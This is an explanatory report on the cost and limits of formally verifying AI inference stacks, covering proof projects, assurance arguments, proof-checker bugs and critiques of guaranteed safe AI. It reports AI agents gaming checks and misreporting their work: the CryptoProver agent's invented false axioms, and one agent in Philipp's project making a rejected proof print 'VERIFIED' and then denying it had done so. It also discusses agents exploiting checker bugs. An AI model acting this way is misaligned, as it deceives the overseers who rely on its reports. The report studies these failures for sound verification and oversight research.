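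| Hardware | One corruption incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours at ByteDance | Usually loud, but corruption is silent | Not reliably: vendor tests found two of eight faulty machines |

The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the layers by risk. Anthropic's routing fault, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and a bug in a rarely used engine feature that may affect almost nobody would each be one entry in a bug count. The entries for numerics also include differences that are not mistakes, as Qin and colleagues point out about their own tests.

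In many of these errors, one part of the system relied on an assumption about another that nobody had checked. Verdi's developers assumed that the network would deliver whole requests, SP1's theorem assumed that jump addresses were already aligned, and Anthropic's code relied on two operations using the same precision. A proof makes such assumptions explicit, but this helps only if someone then checks them.

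### Do people find errors only where they look?

This pattern could be an illusion. Researchers who expect errors at boundaries will look there, and they cannot easily examine closed-source compilers or firmware.

For proved code, there is good evidence against this objection. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately searched for protocol bugs and found none. Six CPU-years of testing with Csmith's random programs exposed no errors in CompCert's verified optimisations. Both studies found errors, but only outside the proved code.

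The objection is much stronger when applied to the rest of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in a few hundred lines of interface code and not in the much larger operating system, but their study excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware. Their results therefore support the claim that boundaries are less reliable than proved code, but not that they are less reliable than everything else. The SP1 audit has a similar bias, because the agent started from an example of a bad assumption and looked for more.

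The open-source engines in AI systems have public bug trackers and receive the most attention. Even for these engines, Liu and colleagues included only resolved reports that developers had labelled as bugs. Their counts, like the reports about compilers, probably understate silent errors. This bias leaves the true share of silent errors unknown, but it strengthens the case for worrying about them.

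A better way to compare layers would be to insert known errors into each one and measure how many the usual tests detect. Researchers have done versions of this separately for specifications, GPU kernels and compilers. Doing it for a complete serving stack would show where tests are weakest, regardless of where people have looked so far. Finding out how often developers make each kind of mistake would still require companies to publish more accounts like Anthropic's.

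## How much work would a verified AI stack take?

At the pace of the original seL4 proofs, a team would need about 18 person-years to prove a small inference engine correct, and about 1,300 for a million-line compiler. In 2026 AI agents began writing most of the proofs, and the human labour fell by a factor of ten or more. A small, purpose-built stack might now take one to eight person-years, not counting the graphics processor's driver and firmware. For a stack of today's mainstream software, reasonable estimates still differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

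### At seL4's pace

The seL4 team proved about 8,500 lines of C correct in 11 person-years, or roughly 770 lines per person-year. The simplest estimate is each component's size divided by that rate. But proofs seem to grow faster than the statements they prove, so in the last column of the table, effort is assumed to grow with the square of a component's size. The two estimates are equal for a component the size of seL4.

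| Component | Lines of code | Person-years, in proportion to size | Person-years, with the square of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels like Vosti's | 3,028 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Inference engine like Vosti's | 14,043 | 18 | 30 |
| Compiler | 1 million | 1,300 | 150,000 |
| Mainstream operating system | 20 million | 26,000 | 61 million |

The last two sizes are round numbers for illustration.

The columns differ so much because they are based on opposite assumptions about whether the compiler can be divided into modules. A million lines of code would make 118 pieces the size of seL4, and at 11 person-years per proof, verifying them would take about 1,300 person-years. This lower figure is based on the compiler dividing cleanly and on joining the pieces taking no work. The higher figure is for a compiler that can't be divided at all. CompCert's separate passes show that a compiler can be divided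 well. PyTorch's compiler would be harder to divide, because many of its silent bugs involve memory layout or changes to shared arrays, which affect several stages at once.

Both columns leave out the reusable tools that the seL4 team had to build. Including them would nearly double every figure. At seL4's cost of $362 per line, the engine would cost about $5 million and the compiler $362 million, including writing the code.

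### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of 2026, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved simple security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's software testing service. Its users write small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to a library, and the service runs them repeatedly on random inputs to look for crashes.

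According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 such tests into theorems and proved them for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never try them all. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, in a formal model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The theorems don't cover the same library's machine code on x86 or Arm servers.

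The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the same project at "a billion lines of Rocq". Nobody will read the proofs whichever count is right, since even 180 million lines would take almost six years at one line per second, day and night. The proof assistant checks them, so people need to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

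The project could grow so large because every library shared one specification, so nobody had to define what a correctly decoded image or parsed file looks like. But a library that always returned a blank image could satisfy the theorem.

The same kind of theorem would be useful for inference engines, where most reported bugs are crashes. It would not have prevented the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, because the servers kept running normally. Proofs did help find errors. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

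### Signal's messaging code

Google DeepMind tried to prove much more specific properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the code that implements the Signal protocol for encrypted messages. The proofs cover authentication, the secrecy of the initial key exchange, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft.

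People guided an agent that wrote the specification in Lean. After they approved it, a team of other agents searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted only proofs that Lean could check against the approved specification. The agents had to prove that the 64-bit Arm machine code meets the specification, so the proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, but DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". As with Anthropic's project, published line counts are an unreliable basis for comparing effort. The time is clearer. A *Wired* article quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the project took four weeks.

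The researchers also ran the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. It identified the vulnerabilities and could not verify those versions, which is good evidence that the specification is strict enough to catch real flaws. The system found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists other omissions: group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels (leaks through things like timing) and key generation. If an app chose predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though every theorem was true.

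The theorems depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of Arm's machine code, which people have to trust. The main xv6 theorem depends on almost the same number. If a careful reviewer could check 100 lines an hour, 26,000 lines would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the agents took to produce the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist used AI agents to verify a system from its software down to its circuits. It also argues that generative AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them.

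### Eleven hours or five months?

Three people spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for elliptic-curve cryptography. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong et al., 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in Claude Fable 5 fees.

Fifteen person-months is about 2,400 working hours, so the agents might seem to have been 200 times as fast. But they had much less to do. The library's arithmetic takes place in a field, a number system in which results wrap around at a prime P. A contract for addition could state that

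value(add(a, b)) = (value(a) + value(b)) mod P.

If P were 17, adding 9 and 12 would have to give 4. CryptoProver started with the contracts for the library's public functions, definitions of terms such as "value", a collection of facts about arithmetic, and the axioms. Its agents wrote the intermediate specifications and the proofs that connected the code to the contracts. The human team had needed to work out both what to prove and how to prove it, and its finished proof had already shown that the code met its contracts.

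The 11.4 hours also exclude the time spent developing CryptoProver. In an earlier attempt, Sun and colleagues removed the proofs from the library, leaving 1,178 gaps for an agent to fill. After 52.2 hours and $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it invented, and all but one of those axioms were false for some inputs. An axiom like "for all numbers a, b and c, c = a + b" would be the same type of mistake, because it doesn't require the output c to be the result of the calculation. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in other modules.

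The agent's instructions prohibited both of these things. The only rule it never broke was the one against changing the specification, which a program enforced after every round. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for the other rules. One rejects any new axiom, another rechecks every file the agent has edited, and a third stops the agent from copying the human proof from the project's history. The model was able to do without the false axioms. When the researchers started it afresh, it found and proved correct versions of all 11 statements for $45.

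CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, using a specification that people wrote from the public standard. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions, which use special processor instructions to handle several numbers at once. In an AI stack, the faster code would be the priority, because almost all of the computation happens in heavily optimised GPU kernels.

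### A compiler inside the program

SafeJIT, a small JavaScript engine, is the case most like an AI compiler. It includes a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a proof that the engine's executables for RISC-V and x86-64 never crash on any input. One researcher guided the AI agents that wrote the engine and the proof. The project took four weeks and produced about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean.

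A JIT compiler generates code on the assumption that a program will keep behaving as it has so far. If an addition has received only small integers, SafeJIT generates a fast integer addition, preceded by a check that the inputs are still small integers. If the check fails, the engine returns to its slower interpreter. The compiler also removes checks that it classifies as unnecessary. If it removes a check that was needed, the program can treat a number as a memory address, which is a common starting point for attacks on web browsers.

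No one can list in advance all the machine code a JIT compiler might generate, so the proof has two steps. The agents wrote a model of the compiler in Lean and proved that it generates safe code for every valid program and every possible guess. They then proved that the compiler in the executable generates exactly the same code as the model. Most of the effort went into this kind of compiler verification, even though the theorem is about a finished binary.

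PyTorch's compiler and Nvidia's driver also generate machine code while the system runs. Proving the binary correct, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6, would remove the need to trust the compilers that built it, but we would still have to trust the ones that run as part of the system.

Ebner's proof doesn't rely on any model of floating-point arithmetic, because it allows each floating-point operation to return any bits. The engine stores a value's type in the same 64 bits as the value itself, so an unusual result could look like a pointer. An integer check after each operation replaces such results with a harmless one. This approach works well for proving that a program doesn't crash, but it couldn't prove anything about logits, since a program that returned random numbers would also pass.

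The proof revealed that the engine did not check whether an instruction-cache flush had succeeded and made unchecked assumptions about the size of the address space. The proof does not establish whether JavaScript programs give the right answers. The engine supports only part of the language and lacks closures and exceptions, which most real JavaScript programs use.

### Why the proof-to-code ratios differ

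*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the usual ratio of proof to code as between 3 and 10. Three of the five systems in the table fall well outside that range.

| System | Lines of proof per line of code | Property | Who wrote most of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vosti's engine | 5 | Identical requests give identical logits | People and AI not compared here; an SMT solver fills in many steps |
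| CompCert, early version | 5 | Compiled programs keep their meaning | People |
| seL4, 2009 | 24 | C code meets its specification | People, with some generated proofs |
| SafeJIT | 75 | The program never crashes | AI agents |
| xv6 | 240 | The console shows only permitted output | AI agents, with some generated proofs |

The ratios don't rank the projects by difficulty. SafeJIT's ratio is three times seL4's, but SafeJIT proves a much weaker property. The SafeJIT and xv6 proofs have to follow individual machine instructions, and one line of C can compile to several instructions. SafeJIT's 485,000 lines also cover two executables that share much of their source code. Counting the shared code once for each executable reduces the ratio from 75 to about 46.

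The figures also depend on what researchers count. Leaving out the general framework and the user programs reduces xv6's ratio to 109, and leaving out the generated proofs reduces seL4's to 19. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives CompCert a ratio of 8, compared with 5 in the table.

A long proof also costs far less when an agent writes it, so agents have less reason than people to keep proofs short. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) found that AI-written proofs were more verbose than human ones. The project's developers used automation and detailed instructions to keep them manageable, and more than half of the proof text was in proofs of under 100 lines. The developers estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, though it varied widely with the algorithm and the model.

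At $3 per line, an engine of Vosti's size would cost about $42,000 and a million-line compiler $3 million. This rate is about a hundredth of seL4's cost per line, but the comparison favors AI because cryptographic functions have precise public standards and clear mathematical definitions, and because it assumes that the cost per line doesn't rise with program length.

### Will verification become cheap?

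In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. For most software, he argues, bugs cost developers less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If proofs became much cheaper, it would make sense to verify far more software. Proof writing also suits language models unusually well, because a proof checker rejects their mistakes and they can try again.

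The evidence from 2026 supports this argument about proofs. Agents wrote nearly all the proofs in the projects above, and small teams finished in weeks or months. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proofs. It estimates that this kind of assurance became 20 to 40 times cheaper. *AI with Authority* goes further and argues that verification now saves time, because people can't otherwise rely on code that agents produce so quickly. However, its author is a formal-methods specialist and does not claim that others would get the same result.

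Kleppmann expected specifications to become the main difficulty, but considered them far quicker to write than proofs. That is true of a sorting function, but less so where people disagree about what a program should do or can't express it mathematically. *Automating Formal Verification* notes that even in pure mathematics, a team of experts took a month just to state one project's main intermediate theorem in Lean.

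A weak specification can also go unnoticed when proofs take little work to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise part of Anthropic's own software, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but point out that it doesn't show the software is correct. The model chose how to describe the code and what to prove about it, and a proof applies only to that description.

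Keles accepts that AI has made formal verification mainstream and is optimistic about it, but objects that people use "formally verified" to mean very different things. The projects of 2026 support this objection. For example, someone who heard that Claude had verified an image library might assume that the library decodes images correctly, when Claude proved only that it doesn't crash.

Better provers can't solve two further problems with an AI stack. Nvidia does not publish what its GPUs' machine instructions do, and the software keeps changing. If an engine's developers merged 40 changes a day and each needed a 35-minute repair, the typical time for xv6, the repairs would take more than 23 hours. Agents could handle several changes in one repair, but each repair would probably take longer in a larger system.

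It is also unclear how well the tools will work on larger programs. Lean's developers said in a 2026 talk that one important technique, in which a tool turns code and its specification into a list of statements to prove, had not yet scaled inside proof assistants.

### A revised estimate

The xv6 project is the best starting point for a new estimate because its theorem covers the system's output, not only whether it crashes. If both researchers worked on it full time for 102 days, it took 0.56 person-years, or 12,000 lines of source code per person-year. That is about 15 times seL4's rate. A more optimistic figure is about 31,000 lines per person-year, which is seL4's rate multiplied by 40, the largest saving in *The Prover Is the Judge*. SafeJIT was faster still, at about 85,000, but no-crash proofs are a poor guide to the effort needed to prove functional correctness.

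The table uses the range of 12,000 to 31,000 lines per person-year. The last column again assumes that effort grows with the square of size, this time starting from xv6. The "small stack" combines an engine and GPU kernels like Vosti's with an operating-system kernel the size of seL4.

| Component | Lines of code | Person-years, in proportion to size | Person-years, with the square of size |
|---|---|---|---|
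| GPU kernels like Vosti's | 3,028 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1 |
| Inference engine like Vosti's | 14,043 | 0.5–1.2 | 2.5 |
| Small stack | 25,571 | 0.8–2.1 | 8 |
| Compiler | 1 million | 32–83 | 13,000 |
| Mainstream operating system | 20 million | 650–1,700 | 5 million |

These figures count only people's time, and they depend on several assumptions:

- Someone can state the property. For an engine that works in bfloat16, nobody yet has a useful bound on the error in the logits.
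- A formal model of the graphics processor exists, covers its rounding and its machine code, and matches the chip.
- The GPU driver, its firmware, and supporting software such as networking and file systems are either correct or someone else's job. The small stack includes none of them.
- The team is as skilled as the ones that set these records. Zeldovich worked on both xv6 and Anthropic's project, and SafeJIT reuses parts of the xv6 framework, so the successes are not independent of one another.
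- The code stays the same while the team works on it.

If the first two assumptions fail, more proof work won't help, because the team would have no theorem to prove. For the small stack, the missing GPU model and error bound are therefore bigger obstacles than writing the proofs.

The most promising way to save effort on the large components is to avoid verifying them. Developers could compile the GPU kernels in advance, prove the resulting machine code correct and run nothing else on the GPU, so the million-line compiler would need no proof. They could also write smaller replacements. LionsOS's Ethernet driver is about an eighth the size of the Linux version, which would reduce the effort about eightfold if effort is proportional to size, and about seventyfold if it grows with the square of size.

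## What would a full assurance argument contain?

An assurance argument is a structured case that a system has a stated property, with the evidence and assumptions for each step. Someone could write one today for a modest claim about an AI service's arithmetic, though some steps would have only tests as evidence and others would have none. An argument that the service never gives a harmful answer fails at its top-level claim, because nobody can state that claim precisely.

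### A tree for one modest claim

Suppose a company wants to show that

*for every request it accepts, the service runs the weights file W, and every logit it computes is within δ of the reference model's.*

The company can split this claim into smaller ones, and split those again, until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. The resulting tree has one branch for identity and one for accuracy. The identity branch covers the claim that the machine is running W and the approved software.

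For one logit, let N be the reference model's value in exact arithmetic and p the value that the service's program would give without rounding. Let m be the value that a formal model of the hardware predicts, and t the value that the real machine produces. Then

|t − N| ≤ |t − m| + |m − p| + |p − N|.

If the chip behaves as modelled, t equals m. If the program is correct apart from rounding, p equals N. That leaves only the rounding error, |m − p|, and someone has to prove that it is at most δ.

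| Layer | Sub-claim | Best evidence in 2026 | Assumption passed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | N is the model that the developers meant to serve | Test: comparison of two implementations | The two do not share an error |
| Rounding | No logit moves by more than δ | None for 16-bit language models; proof for small 32-bit classifiers | Every operation rounds as specified |
| Inference engine | Each request gets its own data and the right weights | Proof that identical requests get identical logits; tests of weight loading | GPU kernels meet their contracts |
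| GPU kernels | Each computes the right function, without races | Proof, in exact arithmetic and at small fixed sizes | Machine code means the same as the source |
| Compilers | Translation preserves meaning | Validation of some model graphs; otherwise mostly tests | The instruction-set model is right |
| Operating system, driver and firmware | The right bytes reach the GPU and nothing overwrites them | Proof for small operating-system kernels; none for GPU drivers or firmware | The hardware keeps programs' memory apart |
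| Chip | It follows its model every time | Test | No fault appears after the test |
| Running bytes | The machine runs the files that the proofs describe | Signatures and attestation | Signing keys stay secret |

Whether the company can make the claim depends on the rounding row. Language models mostly run in 16-bit formats, for which nobody has proved a useful δ. The company could instead run 10,000 requests on both the service and a slow, high-precision reference, and report the largest difference, perhaps 0.03. This would be a useful test result, but it wouldn't rule out a larger difference on another request.

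A complete argument would also need all its evidence to be about the same system, but the evidence in the table comes from separate projects. For example, LARK's theorems are about PTX, while Vosti's GPU kernels are written in Triton, and nobody has connected the two.

### What would remain on trust?

Suppose someone filled every gap and proved the final machine code correct, which would remove the compilers from the argument. The claim would still depend on eight assumptions:

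1. The definition of the reference model and the size of δ are the ones that users need.
2. The proof checkers accept only valid proofs.
3. Where one tool's result becomes another tool's assumption, both tools give it the same meaning.
4. The formal models of the instructions and arithmetic circuits match the chip's design.
5. Each chip works as designed, every time.
6. The GPU driver loads the right code and data and leaves them alone.
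7. The GPU's closed-source firmware does the same.
8. The bytes in the machine are the bytes in the theorem.

More proofs could shrink this list. Nvidia could verify its driver and firmware, for instance, and a team could carry out every proof in one proof assistant, as Erbsen and colleagues did for their light bulb. But no proof can remove the first assumption or the fifth, which concern people's intentions and physical objects. People also have to read the definitions of the claim and the machine, which came to about 26,000 lines for the Signal proof.

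### Can a proof checker be wrong?

A proof assistant passes every proof through a small core checker, so an error in the checker could undermine everything that relies on it. Such errors are rare, but they have occurred. The table draws on release notes from Lean (2026) and Rocq (2025), the vulnerability records *CVE-2026-72705* (NVD, 2026) and *CVE-2026-72714* (OSV, 2026), and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

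| Published | Software | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Rocq before 9.1 | Accepted some recursive functions it should have rejected | Contradictions became provable |
| 22 July 2026 | Lean before 4.32.1 | A malicious program in the same process could trick the core checker | Any theorem accepted, though not by the recommended method for untrusted proofs |
| 28 July 2026 | Lean before 4.32.2 | Skipped a check on certain nested data types | Any theorem accepted, even by the recommended method |
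| 24 August 2026 | Rocq before 9.2 | Missed some recursive calls | A contradiction provable with no axioms |
| 24 August 2026 | Rocq up to 9.2 | A safety check stayed off after the user expected it to resume | Inconsistent definitions accepted |
| September 2026 | Lean up to 4.33.1 | A function for cutting up text was faulty | A meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem passed |

The third bug became public through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted disproof on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Their next major release, Lean 4.33.0, listed five definite soundness fixes, including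 those for the two July bugs. Two of the five bugs affected the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs.

Rocq's August bug is a particular problem for AI-written proofs. Rocq has to reject recursive functions that might never finish, because they can make anything provable. The bug let a user define a statement equivalent to its own negation, from which a contradiction follows. Rocq's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem reported none, so the xv6 project's automatic checks, which list axioms to catch agents that invent them, could not have caught this.

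Older and more cautious systems have had such bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges soundness bugs in Isabelle, and Coq's developers keep a list of critical bugs since version 8.0, some of them unfixed.

A proof written in good faith is unlikely to hit one of these bugs. The risk is greater when developers reward an AI agent for every proof that the checker accepts, because the agent may try millions of routes and keep any that works. The obvious defence, which failed in the Collatz case, is to use several checkers written by different people, and Lean's developers host a site where anyone can submit a checker. In the Collatz case, a separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the bug in Lean's core, but it had an unrelated one. According to Lean's release notes, a single proof can exploit both, as Kumar demonstrated.

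### When the agents' own checks pass

Many verification tools also depend on solvers. If a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them, but if it reports that none exist, there is nothing to check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build a system that accepts such a report only with a certificate, a step-by-step record that a formally verified checker can confirm. The agents, most of them running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. The system certified all 3,726 solver queries that Verus, the tool used for Vosti's engine proof, generated for 20 pieces of Rust code.

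The work revealed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, reads numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it reads 010 as 8. If a file requires statement 8 to be true and statement 10, written 010, to be false, drat-trim wrongly finds a contradiction. Philipp also knows of three bugs in Verus that allow it to accept a false statement. Certificates cannot catch these bugs, because Verus sends the solver the wrong query and the solver's result for that query is correct.

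The agents' own checks missed several errors in their work. The agents wrote a program to confirm that Verus's queries mean what they should. It reported full success in all six rounds of review, but four of those rounds found errors, including one that let the system certify a false result. In another component, Philipp's reviewers inserted 18 errors, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of those 15 would have let false results through, for example by treating "greater than" as "greater than or equal to".

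Philipp then planted defects in different parts of the system to find out which ones its automatic checks would catch.

| Where the defect was | Planted | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates given to a verified checker | 5 | 0 |
| Translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Edits to protected specifications | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden assumptions in proofs | 4 | 2 |
| Tests that test nothing | 7 | 7 |
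| Code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The proved parts caught every defect, but the ordinary code around them let through 14 of 17. After repairs, the system caught all 17, but Philipp had designed the repairs for exactly these defects. In one case, an agent made a change that allowed the program to print "VERIFIED" for a proof that the verified checker had rejected, then reported that it had created nothing.

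Philipp cannot tell from the data whether the agents made honest mistakes or gamed the checks. Almost all the reviewers used the same model as the agents whose work they reviewed, so the reviewers and agents may share blind spots.

### How doubts add up

If all eight assumptions hold, the claim about the logits holds too, because the proofs establish exactly that. The claim can therefore fail only if at least one assumption fails. Write p₁ to p₈ for the chances that each assumption is false. Then

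P(the claim fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈.

| Chance that each assumption is false | Limit from the sum | Chance that at least one is false, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at 1% | 8% | 7.7% |
| Seven at 1%, one at 20% | 27% | 25.4% |
| Seven at 1%, one at 10% | 17% | 16.1% |
| Seven at 0%, one at 20% | 20% | 20% |

The sum is valid whether or not the assumptions are independent. It also shows where more work would help most. If the firmware has a 20% chance of breaking the claim, halving that chance lowers the limit from 27% to 17%, while removing every other doubt lowers it only to 20%. A perfect proof of the inference engine would lower the limit by at most one percentage point.

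The sum is an upper limit because a false assumption does not always make the claim false. For example, a firmware bug might affect only a feature that the service never uses. But the argument might also depend on an unstated assumption, which would add a ninth term.

Redundancy can reduce a doubt much faster, because both components have to fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the standard calculation. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of 1/n². Two proof checkers with a 1% chance of error each would then both be wrong 0.01% of the time. If both fail on the same inputs, the figure is still 1%. Kumar's proof shows that an adversary can create this situation even when the two checkers have no bug in common.

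The percentages here are illustrative because nobody has measured them for an AI stack. Tests provide only rough figures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. The test is also weak evidence of how the car would perform on roads unlike those it covered.

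### What can cover the unproved layers?

A developer can calculate a hash of the weights file, which changes if any byte changes, and sign the hash with a secret key. The server checks the signature before loading the file to confirm that it is the one the developer approved. This check doesn't show that the engine put each weight in the right place or used it correctly. It would not have revealed any of Anthropic's three faults in 2025, since the weights were intact throughout.

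Reproducible builds connect a program to its source code. Several people compile the same source and compare the results, which should be identical bit for bit. A match makes it unlikely that someone tampered with one of the build machines. It doesn't show that the source is correct, and it doesn't reveal a fault in a compiler that everyone used. The method also doesn't cover machine code that torch.compile or the GPU driver generates while the service runs. Philipp's agents rebuild each program from scratch and compare the bits, and each program has a manifest listing everything that must still be trusted. Nobody outside the agents' environment yet signs these manifests or ties them to a particular binary.

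Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software a remote machine has loaded. The processor measures the software as it starts, then signs the measurements with a key built into the chip. The customer compares the measurements with the hashes of the approved software. Attestation is the best available evidence for the last row of the tree, but it identifies the software without showing that the software works. It may also miss changes made in memory after startup.

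Attestation also fails if someone extracts the key. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered attestation keys and showed that an operator could use them to pretend that an AI model was protected by Nvidia's secure mode. The attack needs physical access to the server. A company that runs its own data centre has that access, so attestation is weakest when customers don't trust the company itself.

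Recomputing answers on different hardware can catch errors from any layer that the two machines do not share, but it misses a fault in an engine that both machines run. Different GPU generations also round differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and any error smaller than the tolerance passes. Checking only a sample leaves rare errors undetected for a long time. Suppose a fault corrupts one answer in 10,000 and the company recomputes 1% of answers. On average, a million answers, about 100 of them bad, reach users before the company recomputes a bad one.

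A program can test some of a proof's assumptions at run time. Vosti's proof assumes that all cached values are finite. If the engine checked this and stopped whenever it was false, the proof would no longer need the assumption, and the guarantee would become that the engine returns either the right logits or none. Checksums on the weights and row sums for matrix products work similarly. Each check covers only the quantity it measures, and the code that performs it becomes part of the trusted base unless someone proves it correct.

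### Why "never harmful" has no proof

The company cannot use this tree to claim that no answer is ever harmful. The tree shows, at best, that the service's logits are close to the reference model's, so if the reference model gives a dangerous answer, a perfectly verified service will reproduce it.

The company could try to define the property it needs, Harmless(x, y), for a request x and an answer y. A list of banned phrases is precise, and a program could provably block them all, but a paraphrase would pass. A classifier that scores answers for harm is more flexible. Without knowing anything about the language model, the company could prove that no answer with a score above 0.5 leaves the service. But if the classifier misses one in 1,000 harmful answers, the theorem still holds, and about 1,000 of every million harmful answers reach users.

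Harm also depends on what happens after the answer leaves the machine. The same script for testing passwords can help a network's owner or an intruder. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that a specification of inputs and outputs cannot express such consequences without a model of the world.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes combining three components: a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how reliably the system meets the specification. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The paper ranks approaches to world modeling by how much safety they could provide. Level 0 has no world model, level 1 uses a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 uses causal models that experts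 have fully audited, and level 4 uses models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because its specification covers every possible world.

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also says that large networks' weights are intractable to reason about, and that proofs treating floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. That last objection is too strong where someone can also bound the rounding error. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove things, and that no one could measure the starting conditions accurately enough anyway.

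Martinez Suñé replied to Dickson that the proposal does not require a zero failure rate, because a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. Nora Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. If a machine must stay below 60 degrees, a model that correctly predicts "less than 50" is enough. A prediction of "less than 1,000" would also be correct, but it would not show that the machine stays below 60. One commenter on the post, who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, dismisses the idea that anyone can find models that are both correct and useful for nontrivial safety properties. Another asks what such a model of human psychology would look like. Ammann concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, and recommends the approach for systems such as electrical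 grids and supply chains.

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds understood an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as requiring the machines to prove that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro responded that they meant only that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and a "gatekeeper" program would block everything else. Engineers could plausibly prove that the gatekeeper enforces the list, but the board would still have to judge whether the sequences on it are safe.

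Gatekeepers also don't need to analyse the AI system's weights, because they check only its proposed solution and the accompanying proof. Ammann suggests accepting only solutions that are also provably unique. If the task is to find the prime factors of 91, the system can only return 7 and 13 or refuse, so it has almost no room to hide a message or manipulate the reader. Most of what people ask chatbots to do, such as writing an essay, has no unique correct answer, so this protection doesn't apply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety among its research directions, makes a similar distinction, noting that a physicist can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their mother.

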